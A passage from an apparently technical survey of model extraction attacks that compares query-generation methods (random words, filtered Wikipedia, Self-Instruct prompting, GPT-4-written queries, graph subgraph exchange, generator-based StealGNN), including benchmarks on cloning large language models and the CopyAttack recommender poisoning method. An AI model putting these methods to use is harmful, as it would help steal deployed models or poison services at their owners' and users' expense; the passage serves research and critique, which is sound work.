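One set of queries was made of random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and the other used real Wikipedia text. A typical random-word query included the words "remote Program finance add broader protection", and the target classified it as a negative film review with a probability of 77%.

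Some tasks need two related texts. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three of its words at random. For questions about a passage, they picked random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark.

The table gives accuracy and fidelity in per cent. For question answering, both are F1 scores, which measure how far two answers overlap.

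| Task | Queries | Target accuracy | Random words, accuracy | Random words, fidelity | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 67,349 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 392,702 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 80.4 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
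| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 76.1 | – | – | 66.8 | 72.5 |

Random words worked surprisingly well on the first task, but on yes/no questions the clone did not learn from them. Even the Wikipedia clone barely beat the 62.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer, though its fidelity rose to 84.7% with 50 times as many queries. The classification targets returned soft labels, but switching to hard labels in the Wikipedia runs lowered fidelity by at most 1.3 points.

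Realistic text matters more when there are fewer queries. With about 6,700 queries on film reviews, the extracted model reached 75.9% accuracy using random words and 89.6% using Wikipedia sentences. With ten times as many queries, the gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points.

Much of this success depends on the clone's pretraining, which gives the copier outside knowledge, as a pretrained diffusion model does. Krishna and colleagues also trained a question-answering network without BERT-style pretraining on general text. When trained on the target's answers to real questions, it scored 79.5, but it scored only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words.

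The researchers also tested which nonsense queries were most useful. They trained five targets on the same questions, changing only the random seed. The targets' answers overlapped with an average F1 score of 90.4 on new real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Clones learned more from nonsense queries on which the targets agreed than from an equal number of others. When equally good targets disagree, the answer may be largely an accident of training. An uncertain prediction therefore doesn't always mark a useful query, because the input may have no sensible answer. A copier with access to only one target can't measure this agreement directly.

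### Filtering public text

The random-word method needs thousands of queries. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used only hundreds and found that random words did not work well. Random Wikipedia sentences were also a problem because few were relevant to the task. When they sent such sentences to a hate-speech detector, one class outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1.

Their method chooses Wikipedia sentences that are relevant and varied:

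1. Write a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review."
2. Use a public language model to estimate the probability that each Wikipedia sentence implies the description. Keep the sentence if the probability is at least 0.95.
3. Convert the remaining sentences into vectors and group them into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget.
4. Send the target the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster, and train the clone on the hard labels.

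Step 2 improves authenticity and step 3 improves diversity. Suppose the filter leaves 1,000 sentences, 900 praising films and 100 criticising them, and the budget is 10 queries. A random choice would include about nine sentences of praise. Clustering may give a more even mix if the criticism forms several distinct groups, because each cluster supplies one query regardless of its size.

Dai and colleagues compared MeaeQ with random sentences and with uncertainty sampling, here based on the entropy of the clone's predictions. The table shows average fidelity over ten runs, in per cent:

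| Task | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 201 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 536 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 120 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 320 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 360 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
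| News topics (AG News) | 960 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

The hate-speech clone trained on 191 random sentences scored 45.2% with no measurable variation between runs, so it had probably learned to give the same answer to every input. MeaeQ gains least on news, where Wikipedia already resembles the target's data. A version of random sampling that added sentences over several rounds reached 81.1% there with 360 queries, almost as high as MeaeQ.

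Removing the relevance filter lowered fidelity at every budget tested, but the effect of removing the clustering shrank as the budget grew. If the budget equalled the number of filtered sentences, every sentence would be its own cluster, and the copier would send them all with or without clustering.

MeaeQ needs a description of the task but no seeds. It also needs enough relevant public text, which may be hard to find if the target sorts something like a hospital's internal notes.

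### Prompting a language model with seeds

A language model can expand a seed set directly by writing new text in the style of a few examples. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known procedure. It aimed to teach GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to follow instructions by training it on examples it had written itself. This is self-training rather than extraction, but a copier could use the same steps to write queries.

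The process starts with 175 tasks written by people. Each has an instruction and one worked example, consisting of an output and, where the task needs one, an input. For instance, the instruction might be to classify a review, with the review as the input and "positive" as the output. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight instructions at random, six from the human-written tasks and two from those the model has already generated.
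2. Put them in a prompt and have the model write new instructions.
3. Reject any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool, or that mentions images or other things the model can't process.
4. Have the model write inputs and outputs for the remaining instructions, and add the valid tasks to the pool.

There are about 37 billion ways to choose six of the 175 human-written tasks, so the prompt can be different every time. The two generated instructions add variety beyond the human-written tasks, while the other six keep the prompt close to human writing. Different prompts can still produce similar instructions, so the check in step 3 is necessary.

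That check uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The words needn't be next to each other. If the texts have m and n words and the shared sequence has L, the usual form of the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n)

A new instruction enters the pool only if its score against every existing instruction is below 0.7. Take these two, with seven words each:

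- "Write a short poem about the sea"
- "Write a short story about the sea"

"Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" share six of their seven words, so their score is 12/14, or about 0.86. If the poem instruction is already in the pool, the procedure rejects the story instruction, although the tasks are different. "Compose some verses on the ocean" has six words and shares only "the" with the poem instruction. Its score is 2/13, or about 0.15, so the procedure accepts it even though it asks for nearly the same thing. The rule compares only wording, so it can miss instructions that repeat a meaning in different words. MeaeQ's clustering compares vectors that represent meaning, so it should be better at spotting these near-copies.

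### The size and quality of the Self-Instruct data

The 175 seeds grew into 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. To check their quality, one of the researchers examined 200 instructions, with one example for each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

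The low score for outputs matters less in extraction because the copier would replace the generated outputs with the target's answers. The generator would only have to supply the instructions and inputs, which are better.

Generated inputs can also favour one class. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues asked a model for example inputs for detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, they therefore had the model choose a label first and then write an input to match. A copier could balance the classes the same way and still use the target's answer as the final label.

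Training on the generated data raised GPT-3's score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, scored 40.8. In a separate test on 252 everyday requests, human ratings improved with the amount of generated data but almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, so more than two-thirds of the instructions added little.

In another run, the researchers replaced all the outputs with answers from a newer version of InstructGPT and trained GPT-3 on those. The resulting model did 10% better in the human ratings. This is close to extraction, but OpenAI both supplied the answers and ran the training service, so it is distillation with consent. The researchers measured response quality, not fidelity.

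Three later methods for training language models keep much of this procedure, though none is an extraction attack. *REFINE-AF* (2025) uses the same 175 seeds with small open models, which suggests that the generator doesn't have to be very large. *SeRL* (2025) keeps the 0.7 threshold but also has the model answer each new instruction several times. It drops the instruction if too many or too few of the answers agree, which removes tasks that are too easy or too hard. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of the seeds during training, based on records of how training is going. This makes it the closest of the three to the query-and-retrain loop.

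### Queries written from class names

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, did use a language model for extraction. They copied one model that sorts BBC news items into five topics and another that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-4 wrote the queries from the names of the classes, without any real seeds:

1. Ask GPT-4 for texts of each class, and discard any that the target puts in a different class.
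2. Augment the set by adding random noise to a text and increasing it gradually until the target's label changes. Keep the noisy versions from before the change.
3. Discard texts for which the target's probabilities are unusual for their class, and train the clone on the rest.

The table compares clones trained with and without step 2, in per cent:

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Accuracy, augmented | Fidelity, augmented | Accuracy, not augmented | Fidelity, not augmented |
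|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 95.5 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| IMDB | 86.7 | 77.9 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 71.4 |

Augmentation raises fidelity by almost nine points on both datasets. But it also adds about 2,000 samples per news topic to the 200 that GPT-4 wrote, and 1,000 per class to the 100 reviews. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether noisy samples near the boundary are especially useful or whether the clone just benefits from more data.

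Ye and colleagues also don't explain how they add noise to a text such as a film review. They describe the noise as Gaussian, meaning random numbers added to the sample, which makes sense for pixels. If they added the numbers to word vectors, the target would have to accept vectors as queries, which a text-only service does not.

Without augmentation, GPT-4's texts did only a little better on news than random words, which gave 74.8% accuracy. On IMDB the gap was wider, with 72.8% for GPT-4's texts and 62.4% for random words. On news, increasing the number of GPT-4 texts from 150 to 200 per topic raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.2%, but increasing it from 250 to 300 added only 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later texts were redundant.

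The rules for discarding texts probably limit the clone's fidelity to the target. If GPT-4 writes a positive review and the target labels it negative, step 1 removes it. Step 2 keeps only noisy versions whose label hasn't changed. The clone is therefore never trained on texts where the target disagrees with the intended class, although those would teach it the most about the target's mistakes. Ye and colleagues argue that the selection still carries traces of the target's biases, but keeping the rejected texts with the target's labels would convey those biases more directly.

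The reported fidelity on IMDB also varies. It is 86.7% in the main results but no higher than 81.6% in the test of different sample sizes. GPT-4 may also have seen IMDB reviews during training. The researchers made a new dataset to rule out this kind of overlap, but it contains only images.

Putting these results next to those of Dai and colleagues gives a rough idea of what each source of text is worth. The table shows fidelity on IMDB with about 200 labelled texts:

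| Source of the queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Random Wikipedia sentences | 59.8% |
| GPT-4, not augmented | 71.4% |
| Short film reviews from SST-2 | 72.3% |
| Wikipedia sentences chosen by MeaeQ | 73.4% |
| Real IMDB reviews | 80.0% |

The GPT-4 figure comes from a different target with an older architecture, and the copier also had to query any texts that step 1 discarded. The other four rows share a target and are directly comparable. MeaeQ needed 320 queries to match 200 real reviews, so even a small seed set of real texts is valuable.

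### The number of seeds and the variety of prompts

When the target is a large language model, it answers with whole texts instead of labels. Research on copying such models has measured the effect of the query budget more clearly than the effect of the seed set. *Yes, My LoRD* (2024) drew questions at random from an existing dataset, starting with four and adding more until the clone stopped improving. With its training method, the clone reached that point with about 87% fewer queries than with ordinary training on the target's answers. The training method can therefore reduce the number of queries needed, but the result doesn't show how many seeds a copier needs to write good queries.

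*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks six attacks on an open model with 70 billion weights, using clones with 8 billion. Four attacks take their queries from a fixed pool, one applies templates to questions from the pool, and one, QEDKS, expands seed questions through templates and follow-up questions. QEDKS and one of the fixed-pool attacks, SeqKD, both train the clone directly on the target's answers, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether expanding seed questions works better than drawing queries from a pool. The benchmark tests both with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries but does not vary the number of seeds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that the ranking of the six attacks depends on the measure used.

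*MapSteal* (2026) also grows its queries from a fixed set of starting points, called roots. After each answer, it adds new topics under the root that led to the question. It chooses the next root partly by how often it has already expanded each one, which should keep one productive root from using up the whole budget. Self-Instruct limits this risk by drawing its seeds at random.

The clearest evidence that varied prompts help model extraction comes from *StolenLoRA* (2025), an attack on image models that uses a language model to write descriptions for an image generator. Removing the language model made the clone less accurate. For text, later work has reused Self-Instruct's 175 seeds by convention. To find out whether 20 would be enough, researchers would have to vary the number of seeds while keeping the generator, budget and training method the same.

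## Exchanging subgraphs between real graphs

Two graphs, like two sentences, have no obvious halfway point. *G-Mixup* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why mixup doesn't carry over from images to graphs: graphs differ in size, their nodes have no fixed order, and graphs from different classes often have very different structures. Averaging graphs also creates fractional edges, the same problem that gradient steps have.

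Pixels in the same position in two photographs correspond to each other, but rows in the same position in two adjacency matrices may not, because a graph's nodes can be listed in any order. A graph with ten nodes has 3,628,800 possible orders. If the atoms of a water molecule are listed as hydrogen, oxygen, hydrogen, the bonds join atoms 1 and 2 and atoms 2 and 3. If the oxygen is listed first, they join atoms 1 and 2 and atoms 1 and 3. Averaging these two matrices gives a triangle with one whole bond and two half bonds, which isn't water, even though both matrices describe water.

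Most workarounds for these problems come from research on data augmentation, which makes extra training samples from existing ones. As with images, the copier can get each mixture's label from the target, so labels matter here only if a method needs them to make the new graph.

### Mixing whole graphs

*ifMixup* (Guo and Mao, 2021) takes the nodes in whatever order they come. It adds dummy nodes, which have no edges and all-zero features, to the smaller graph until both graphs are the same size. It then applies the mixup formula to the adjacency matrices and the features, with λ as the weight of graph A.

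With λ = 0.7, an edge found only in graph A gets a weight of 0.7, one found only in graph B gets 0.3, and one found in both gets 1. The weights reveal both original graphs unless λ is 0.5. Guo and Mao use this to prove that, when the possible node features are linearly independent, two different pairs of graphs can't produce the same mixture, which rules out manifold intrusion.

The arbitrary node order does little harm. On NCI1, the set of chemical compounds, ifMixup raised one network's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.9%. Reshuffling the nodes of one graph in each pair every 10, 30 or 60 passes through the data left accuracy between 81.8% and 82.1%. Mixing only graphs of the same size lowered it to 79.5%, but shuffling their nodes raised it to 81.2%. Variety among the mixtures therefore seems to matter more than matching the nodes sensibly.

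ifMixup needs no labels to make a mixture, but a copier can send the result only if the target accepts fractional edges. Rounding doesn't help. With λ = 0.7, the weights of 0.7 and 1 become 1 and the weight of 0.3 becomes 0, which restores graph A's edges exactly.

G-Mixup avoids fractional edges by mixing probabilities instead of graphs:

1. Group the graphs by class and sort the nodes of each graph, for example by their number of edges.
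2. For each class, estimate a table of the probability that nodes at any two positions share an edge. This table approximates a graphon, a function that gives edge probabilities for graphs of any size.
3. Take a weighted average of the tables for two classes.
4. To make a new graph, give each node a random position in the averaged table, and join each pair of nodes with the probability in their cell.

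If the two best-connected nodes share an edge in 90% of the graphs in one class and 30% in the other, an equal mixture gives that cell a probability of 0.6. Each edge in a new graph is either present or absent, but the node features are still averages, so a node may be three-quarters carbon and one-quarter nitrogen.

Step 1 needs labels, and a copier could use the target's hard labels. The method also needs enough graphs per class, but on COIL-DEL, the set of graphs derived from images, Zhu and colleagues' attacker has fewer than four seeds per class on average. With four graphs, each estimated probability could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 before any smoothing. *From Moments to Models* (2025) estimates several graphons per class instead of one and reports the highest accuracy on six of seven benchmarks, but dividing a class into groups leaves even fewer graphs for each estimate.

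*EPIC* (2023) describes two more approaches in its overview of earlier work. S-Mixup trains a network to match the nodes of two graphs before mixing their features. Manifold Mixup averages the vectors that a network computes for two whole graphs. A copier could average vectors this way inside the clone, but doing so would not produce a graph to send to the target.

### Moving clusters of nodes

Moving a subgraph from one real graph into another avoids averaging, so no edge is fractional and every node keeps the features of a real node. The difficulty is connecting the subgraph to the rest of the graph that receives it.

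Park, Shim and Yang (2021), in *Graph Transplant*, choose which subgraph to move by saliency, a measure of how strongly each node affects a model's prediction. They compute it from the gradient of the model's loss, so they need a trained model and a label. They take clusters around salient nodes in the first graph and use them to replace clusters around random nodes in the second. Both cuts break edges, so new ones must be added. If the first cut breaks three edges and the second breaks five, the simpler version adds four, half the total, between randomly chosen nodes that lost an edge. This roughly preserves the average number of edges per node. A more elaborate version trains a small network to predict where edges should go.

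*Model-Agnostic Augmentation for Accurate Graph Classification* (Yoo, Shim and Kang, 2022) introduces SubMix, which needs no new edges. According to *Data Augmentation on Graphs* (2022), SubMix replaces one connected cluster with another of the same size and keeps the edges that joined the original cluster to the rest of the graph. It then sets the label according to the share of edges that came from the inserted cluster. Someone extracting a model could skip the labeling, since it doesn't affect the generated graph.

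| Method | What it combines | Labels needed to make a graph? | Could a target that accepts only ordinary graphs read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ifMixup | Whole graphs, after padding | No | No, it has fractional edges |
| G-Mixup | Edge probabilities for each class | Yes | Only if it accepts averaged features |
| Graph Transplant | Salient clusters | Yes, and a trained model | Yes |
| SubMix | Clusters of equal size | No | Yes |

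Augmentation results are a poor guide to choosing a method for model extraction. Yoo and colleagues report that SubMix outperforms existing methods, but *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives it an accuracy of only 60.1% on PROTEINS, a standard set of protein graphs. Guo and Mao got 74.5% with the same type of network and no augmentation. Because the settings differ, the gap shows how much scores depend on the experiment, not that SubMix does harm. The scores also measure accuracy rather than fidelity, which is how closely a copy's predictions match those of the original model.

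### The MSA-AD method

Zhu and colleagues adapted the exchange of clusters to model extraction in a method called MSA-AD. The last two letters stand for authenticity and diversity. It needs no labels and makes no use of the clone. To make one new graph from a seed, the copier follows these steps:

1. Pick a second seed at random, excluding any that has already been paired with the first.
2. Pick a random node in each graph.
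3. Expand from that node to form a connected cluster containing a set share, γ, of the graph's nodes. The main experiments use γ = 0.1, or 10%.
4. Rank the nodes in each cluster by PageRank. This algorithm, first used for web pages, scores a node by how often someone would visit it while walking along edges at random and occasionally jumping to a random node.
5. Match the highest-ranked node in one cluster with the highest-ranked in the other, the second with the second, and so on.
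6. Replace the edges and node features of the first cluster with those of the second.

The matching in step 5 is meant to prevent a well-connected node from being swapped with a poorly connected one, which would change the graph's statistics more. The copier can calculate the PageRank scores once for each seed and reuse them in every round. Node features move as complete vectors because editing individual values could produce an impossible combination.

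Zhu and colleagues describe an exchange that alters both graphs, but their printed algorithm returns only the first. Each round uses every seed once as the first graph. The queries don't depend on the clone, so the copier could generate all 20 rounds before sending any.

The ban on repeated pairs limits how small the seed set can be. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein graphs in six classes, the attacker has 60 seeds. These form 1,770 pairs, enough for the 1,200 graphs that 20 rounds require. If altering either graph in a pair uses up the pair, the seed set needs at least 41 graphs to last 20 rounds, which would use all 820 of their pairs.

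### An exchange between two ten-node graphs

Suppose the two graphs have these edges:

- Graph 1: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 2–6, 2–7, 3–8, 8–9 and 9–10.
- Graph 2: a–b, a–c, b–c, a–d, a–e, b–f, e–g, g–h, f–i and i–j.

With γ = 0.3, each cluster has three nodes. The cluster in the first graph contains nodes 1, 2 and 3, and the cluster in the second contains nodes a, b and c. Each node's only feature is a colour. The PageRank scores below assume the usual 85% chance of following an edge and 15% chance of jumping.

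| Rank in cluster | Graph 1 node | Score | Colour | Graph 2 node | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.205 | Red | a | 0.179 | Green |
| Second | 2 | 0.162 | Red | b | 0.134 | Yellow |
| Third | 3 | 0.105 | Blue | c | 0.091 | Green |

Node 1 therefore matches a, node 2 matches b, and node 3 matches c. The first cluster has two internal edges, 1–2 and 1–3, while the second is a triangle. The exchange adds the edge 2–3 to graph 1, so its cluster becomes a triangle too. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 become green, yellow and green. If the five edges that join the cluster to the rest of the graph stay where they are, the new graph has ten edges instead of nine, and seven of its ten nodes are unchanged.

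In the other direction, graph 2 loses the edge b–c. Which edge it loses depends on the matching. Node a takes the place of node 1, the centre of the incoming cluster, so it keeps all four of its edges. If c had taken that place, graph 2 would have lost a–b, and its best-connected node would have had only three edges.

### Unequal clusters and border edges

Zhu and colleagues don't fully specify some of these steps. First, γ is a share of each graph's own nodes, so a graph with 20 nodes gives a cluster of two and one with 40 gives a cluster of four. The nodes in these clusters can't be matched one to one. The copier could drop the two lowest-ranked nodes from the larger cluster or use the first graph's cluster size for both. SubMix avoids the problem by taking clusters of equal size.

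The paper also doesn't define what happens to edges that cross a cluster's border. Deleting all five in the example would cut the cluster off from the rest of graph 1 and leave nodes 4, 5, 6 and 7 with no edges. Keeping these edges in place, as SubMix does, is the more natural reading, and the very small changes that Zhu and colleagues measured in their graphs support it.

Even with the border edges in place, the new features may not fit the neighboring nodes. If a carbon and a chlorine atom at the tip of one molecule replace two carbons in a ring, the chlorine ends up with two bonds instead of its usual one. PageRank doesn't prevent this because the method matches nodes by their rank within the cluster, not by their scores, so the best-connected node of a remote cluster can match the best-connected node of a central one.

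The rule for expanding a cluster is also open. Adding all of a node's neighbours before moving on tends to produce stars, and following one edge after another tends to produce chains, but the choice makes no difference for the smallest clusters.

### What a 10% exchange changes

The clusters in the main experiments are very small. Dividing the total number of nodes in each dataset by the number of graphs gives the average size:

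| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes in total | Nodes per graph | 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 600 | 19,580 | 32.6 | 3.3 |
| COIL-DEL | 3,900 | 83,995 | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 122,747 | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| TRIANGLES | 45,000 | 938,438 | 20.9 | 2.1 |

*Data Augmentation for Graph Data* (Marrium and Mahmood, 2022) lists the same averages for the first three. TRIANGLES is an artificial dataset in which a graph's class is the number of triangles it contains.

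The exchange therefore removes only two or three nodes from an average graph. A connected cluster of two nodes always consists of a single edge, so exchanging one such cluster for another doesn't change the structure inside it. If the border edges also stay in place, the new graph has the same adjacency matrix as the seed and differs only in the features of two nodes. The PageRank match then determines only which node gets which features.

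Three connected nodes form either a chain or a triangle. Exchanging a chain for a triangle adds one edge, as in the example, and the reverse removes one. Exchanging two chains changes nothing if their middle nodes match, and otherwise moves one edge. Three-atom rings are rare in molecules, so most exchanges on NCI1 would be between two chains. Exchanges between larger graphs involve more nodes, for example five out of 50, so some will alter the structure more.

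This is an inference from the dataset sizes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss, but one of their measurements fits it well. They report that graphs made by MSA-AD differ from the originals by an average of 0.01794872 triangles, which is 7/390, and COIL-DEL has 390 seeds. The table doesn't name its dataset, but if it covers one new graph per seed and averages absolute differences, at most seven of the 390 new graphs have a different number of triangles from their originals. COIL-DEL's graphs come from a method that divides an image into triangles, so adding or removing almost any edge would change the count.

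At γ = 0.1, MSA-AD therefore mostly exchanges node features. On TRIANGLES, exchanging two-node clusters can't change a graph's true class, because the number of triangles stays the same. The query can still be useful, since the new features may cause the target to give a different label, and the clone should copy that mistake.

Small exchanges also allow many different queries. COIL-DEL's graphs have 54.2 edges on average, so 390 seeds have about 21,100 in total. Each edge is a possible two-node cluster, which gives roughly 446 million ways to replace a cluster in one seed with a cluster from another. But every resulting graph differs from its seed at only two nodes, so it shares the main weakness of perturbed images. Exchanging two nodes won't produce an overall shape that none of the seeds has.

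Zhu and colleagues found that a larger γ usually improved MSA-AD's fidelity. Larger clusters allow more structural change, but they also exchange more features, so this result doesn't show which of the two helped. Exchanging the same features while keeping every edge unchanged would separate the two effects.

### Generating whole graphs without real data

A copier with no seeds has to invent both the structure and the features. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, do this with a method called StealGNN. It copies models that classify nodes or predict missing edges, but not models that classify whole graphs. The attack on node classifiers works as follows:

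1. A generator turns a vector of random numbers into features for 250 nodes, with every value between −1 and 1.
2. A second part of the generator supplies the edges. One version joins nodes whose features are similar enough. Another learns the adjacency matrix directly, with the help of a network that practises restoring features after some have been set to zero. The simplest version links each node only to itself.
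3. The target returns a hard label for every node, and the clone trains on these labels.
4. The generator learns to make graphs on which the clone and the target disagree or, in the version that usually did best, graphs on which two clones disagree, as in DisGUIDE.

The table shows fidelity in per cent for the two-clone version. The target is a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network. Cora, Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv are networks of papers that cite one another, and A-Computers is a network of products that customers buy together. The random graphs come from an untrained generator.

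| Dataset | Real training data | Random graphs | Generated, self-links only | Generated, learned edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 92.84 | 81.79 | 93.39 | 93.79 |
| Pubmed | 97.86 | 76.54 | 94.51 | 95.05 |
| A-Computers | 87.34 | 63.85 | 83.21 | 83.64 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 85.93 | 68.59 | 81.16 | 80.81 |

Training the generator adds 12 to 20 points over random graphs and comes within about five points of real data on every dataset. On Cora it does slightly better than real data.

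The table doesn't support Zhuang and colleagues' claim that learned edges account for much of this success by allowing more varied structures. Graphs with no edges between nodes do almost as well, and slightly better on OGB-Arxiv. With two other types of target, learned edges added about five points on A-Computers but no more than about one point on the other datasets. As with MSA-AD at its 10% setting, most of the useful variation seems to come from the node features.

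The generated features need not resemble real ones. Cora's features record which words a paper contains, so a negative value has no meaning. MSA-AD, by contrast, sends only feature vectors that belong to real nodes.

The reported budget of 100 queries is also larger than it looks. Each query is a graph with 250 nodes, so 100 queries return 25,000 labels. A model that classifies whole graphs would return only 100, one per graph. Zhuang and colleagues describe each query as covering two updates of the generator and five of the clone, so the attack may send more than 100 graphs.

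The closest test of invented graphs against such a model is a baseline in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which adds random graphs that follow the distribution of the real ones. With the same number of queries, this baseline improved fidelity on COIL-DEL less than MSA-AD did for all three types of target. However, it generates graphs by a fixed procedure, and a generator trained against the target might do better.

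## Copying node features instead of inventing them

MSA-AD copies complete feature vectors because editing values one at a time can produce contradictions. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, gradient edits turn a social-network user into a seven-year-old with more than 20 years of work experience.

### Three ways to make a user record

Suppose a copier has four real user records:

| User | Age | Years of work |
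|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 3 |
| C | 37 | 15 |
| D | 70 | 45 |

If the clone scales age from 0 to 100 and years of work from 0 to 50, a gradient step of 0.1 changes age by 10 years and work by 5. Suppose user C is 37 with 15 years of work. Three steps that lower age and raise years of work change the user to age 27 with 20 years of work, then 17 with 25, then 7 with 30.

The copier could instead draw each column independently, taking the age from one random user and the years of work from another. This keeps each column's distribution, so each of the four ages still comes up a quarter of the time. But six of the 16 combinations describe someone who started work before the age of 15, and four of those six have more years of work than years of age. The correlation between the columns falls from 0.98 in the real table to zero across the 16 combinations.

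Copying a whole record takes both values from the same user, so the ages and work histories still belong together.

| Method | Example | Keeps each column's distribution? | Keeps the relations among columns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient edits | Age 7, 30 years of work | No | No |
| Independent columns | Age 7, 45 years of work | Yes | No |
| Copying a record | Age 37, 15 years of work | Yes | Yes |

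*First to Possess His Statistics* (2021) describes an attack for a copier who has no records, only published statistics about the training data, such as means, variances, minimums and maximums. Each statistic describes a single column, so on its own it can't show that older users have usually worked longer. The attack needs enough statistics for every class, and these per-class statistics may recover part of the relation. If one class is mostly schoolchildren and another mostly pensioners, their averages pair low ages with short work histories and high ages with long ones.

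Copying also can't produce a combination of features that the seeds lack. A 37-year-old who has never worked is possible, and independent draws would produce one, but copying from these four users never will. If the target treats such people differently, the clone won't learn that. *TabKD* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier attack on tabular models for not covering combinations of features systematically and for generating records that were too similar.

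Copying a complete record from an ordinary table is useless as a query, because the copier already has the target's label for that record and would get the same answer again. Copying features helps only when the record is part of a larger input, such as one node in a graph, because the copied features then appear in a new position.

### Real features in the wrong place

The new position can create a contradiction, as with the chlorine atom that moved into a ring and ended up with two bonds. The feature vector and the arrangement of bonds are both real, but they are incompatible.

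Moving a cluster instead of a single node reduces the mismatch, because the edges inside the cluster move with the features. The mismatch can still occur at the cluster's border. In COIL-DEL, whose graphs are derived from images, a node has about five edges on average. A connected pair of nodes therefore has one edge between them and about eight to the rest of the graph. If those eight edges stay in place, each one joins a node with copied features to a node with its original ones.

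Copying node features is particularly awkward for COIL-DEL because the features include the node's position in the image. The graphs are made by finding corners in a picture and joining them into triangles, so the edges depend on where the corners are. If a corner near the top left receives the coordinates of a corner near the bottom right of another picture, its edges still lead to its old neighbours. They now stretch across the image and may cross other edges, and the original procedure would never produce such crossings.

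Zhu and colleagues argue that the distribution of features should match the original data because MSA-AD only transfers existing vectors, but they did not measure authenticity at the level of features. Their argument is reasonable for the features taken by themselves. It doesn't cover the relation between a node's features and those of its neighbours, which a graph neural network uses to make its prediction.

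All six of their measures of authenticity concern structure, such as the number of triangles, so an exchange that altered only features would score a perfect zero on each, however implausible the result. MSA-AD mostly exchanges features at its main setting, so its very low scores are weak evidence that its changes are plausible. For molecules, a simple additional test would compare how often each pair of elements shares a bond in real and generated graphs. Counting bonds per atom would also catch the chlorine with two bonds.

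### Copied profiles in recommender systems

Zhu and colleagues cite two studies of recommender systems to support the claim that copying is hard to notice. One is *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020). Its attack, CopyAttack, is a form of data poisoning, not model extraction. The attacker adds fake users to a recommender system so that it promotes a chosen item.

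Earlier poisoning attacks invented the fake users' profiles, and defenders could easily detect them because their patterns differed from those of real users. Fan and colleagues instead take real profiles from another service that offers many of the same items. For example, two film sites may share thousands of titles, so the viewing history of a user on one site is a believable history on the other. The attack repeats these steps:

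1. Choose a real profile from the other service.
2. Decide how much of the profile to keep around the promoted item, since a long profile costs more to reproduce and may include irrelevant items.
3. Add the profile to the target service as a new user.
4. Check how often the promoted item appears in the recommendations for a few accounts that the attacker set up beforehand, and use the result to improve later choices.

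The selection in step 1 is learned, whereas MSA-AD picks nodes at random. To simplify the choice, Fan and colleagues arrange similar profiles in a tree. With 10,000 profiles and ten branches at each level, the attacker makes four choices among ten instead of one among 10,000.

The comparison with graph classification is weaker than the citation suggests. A profile in CopyAttack is the list of items a user has interacted with. If users and items are the nodes of a graph, this list is the user's set of edges, so copying a profile connects the new user to the same items. MSA-AD copies a node's features but not its connections to other nodes, which is how the misplaced chlorine arises. Even CopyAttack doesn't always copy a whole profile, because step 2 can shorten it.

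### Filling in unknown neighbours

In node classification, a copier can have real features for some nodes but not for their neighbors. Someone who opens a few accounts on a social network knows those accounts' profiles and can see their connections, but the connected users' profiles may be private. The target model's prediction for each account also depends on those hidden profiles.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, fill in the missing features from the known nodes nearby:

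x′ = α · (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ/Dⱼ + (1 − α) · (1/m) Σₖ xₖ/Dₖ

- x′ is the synthetic feature vector for the unknown node.
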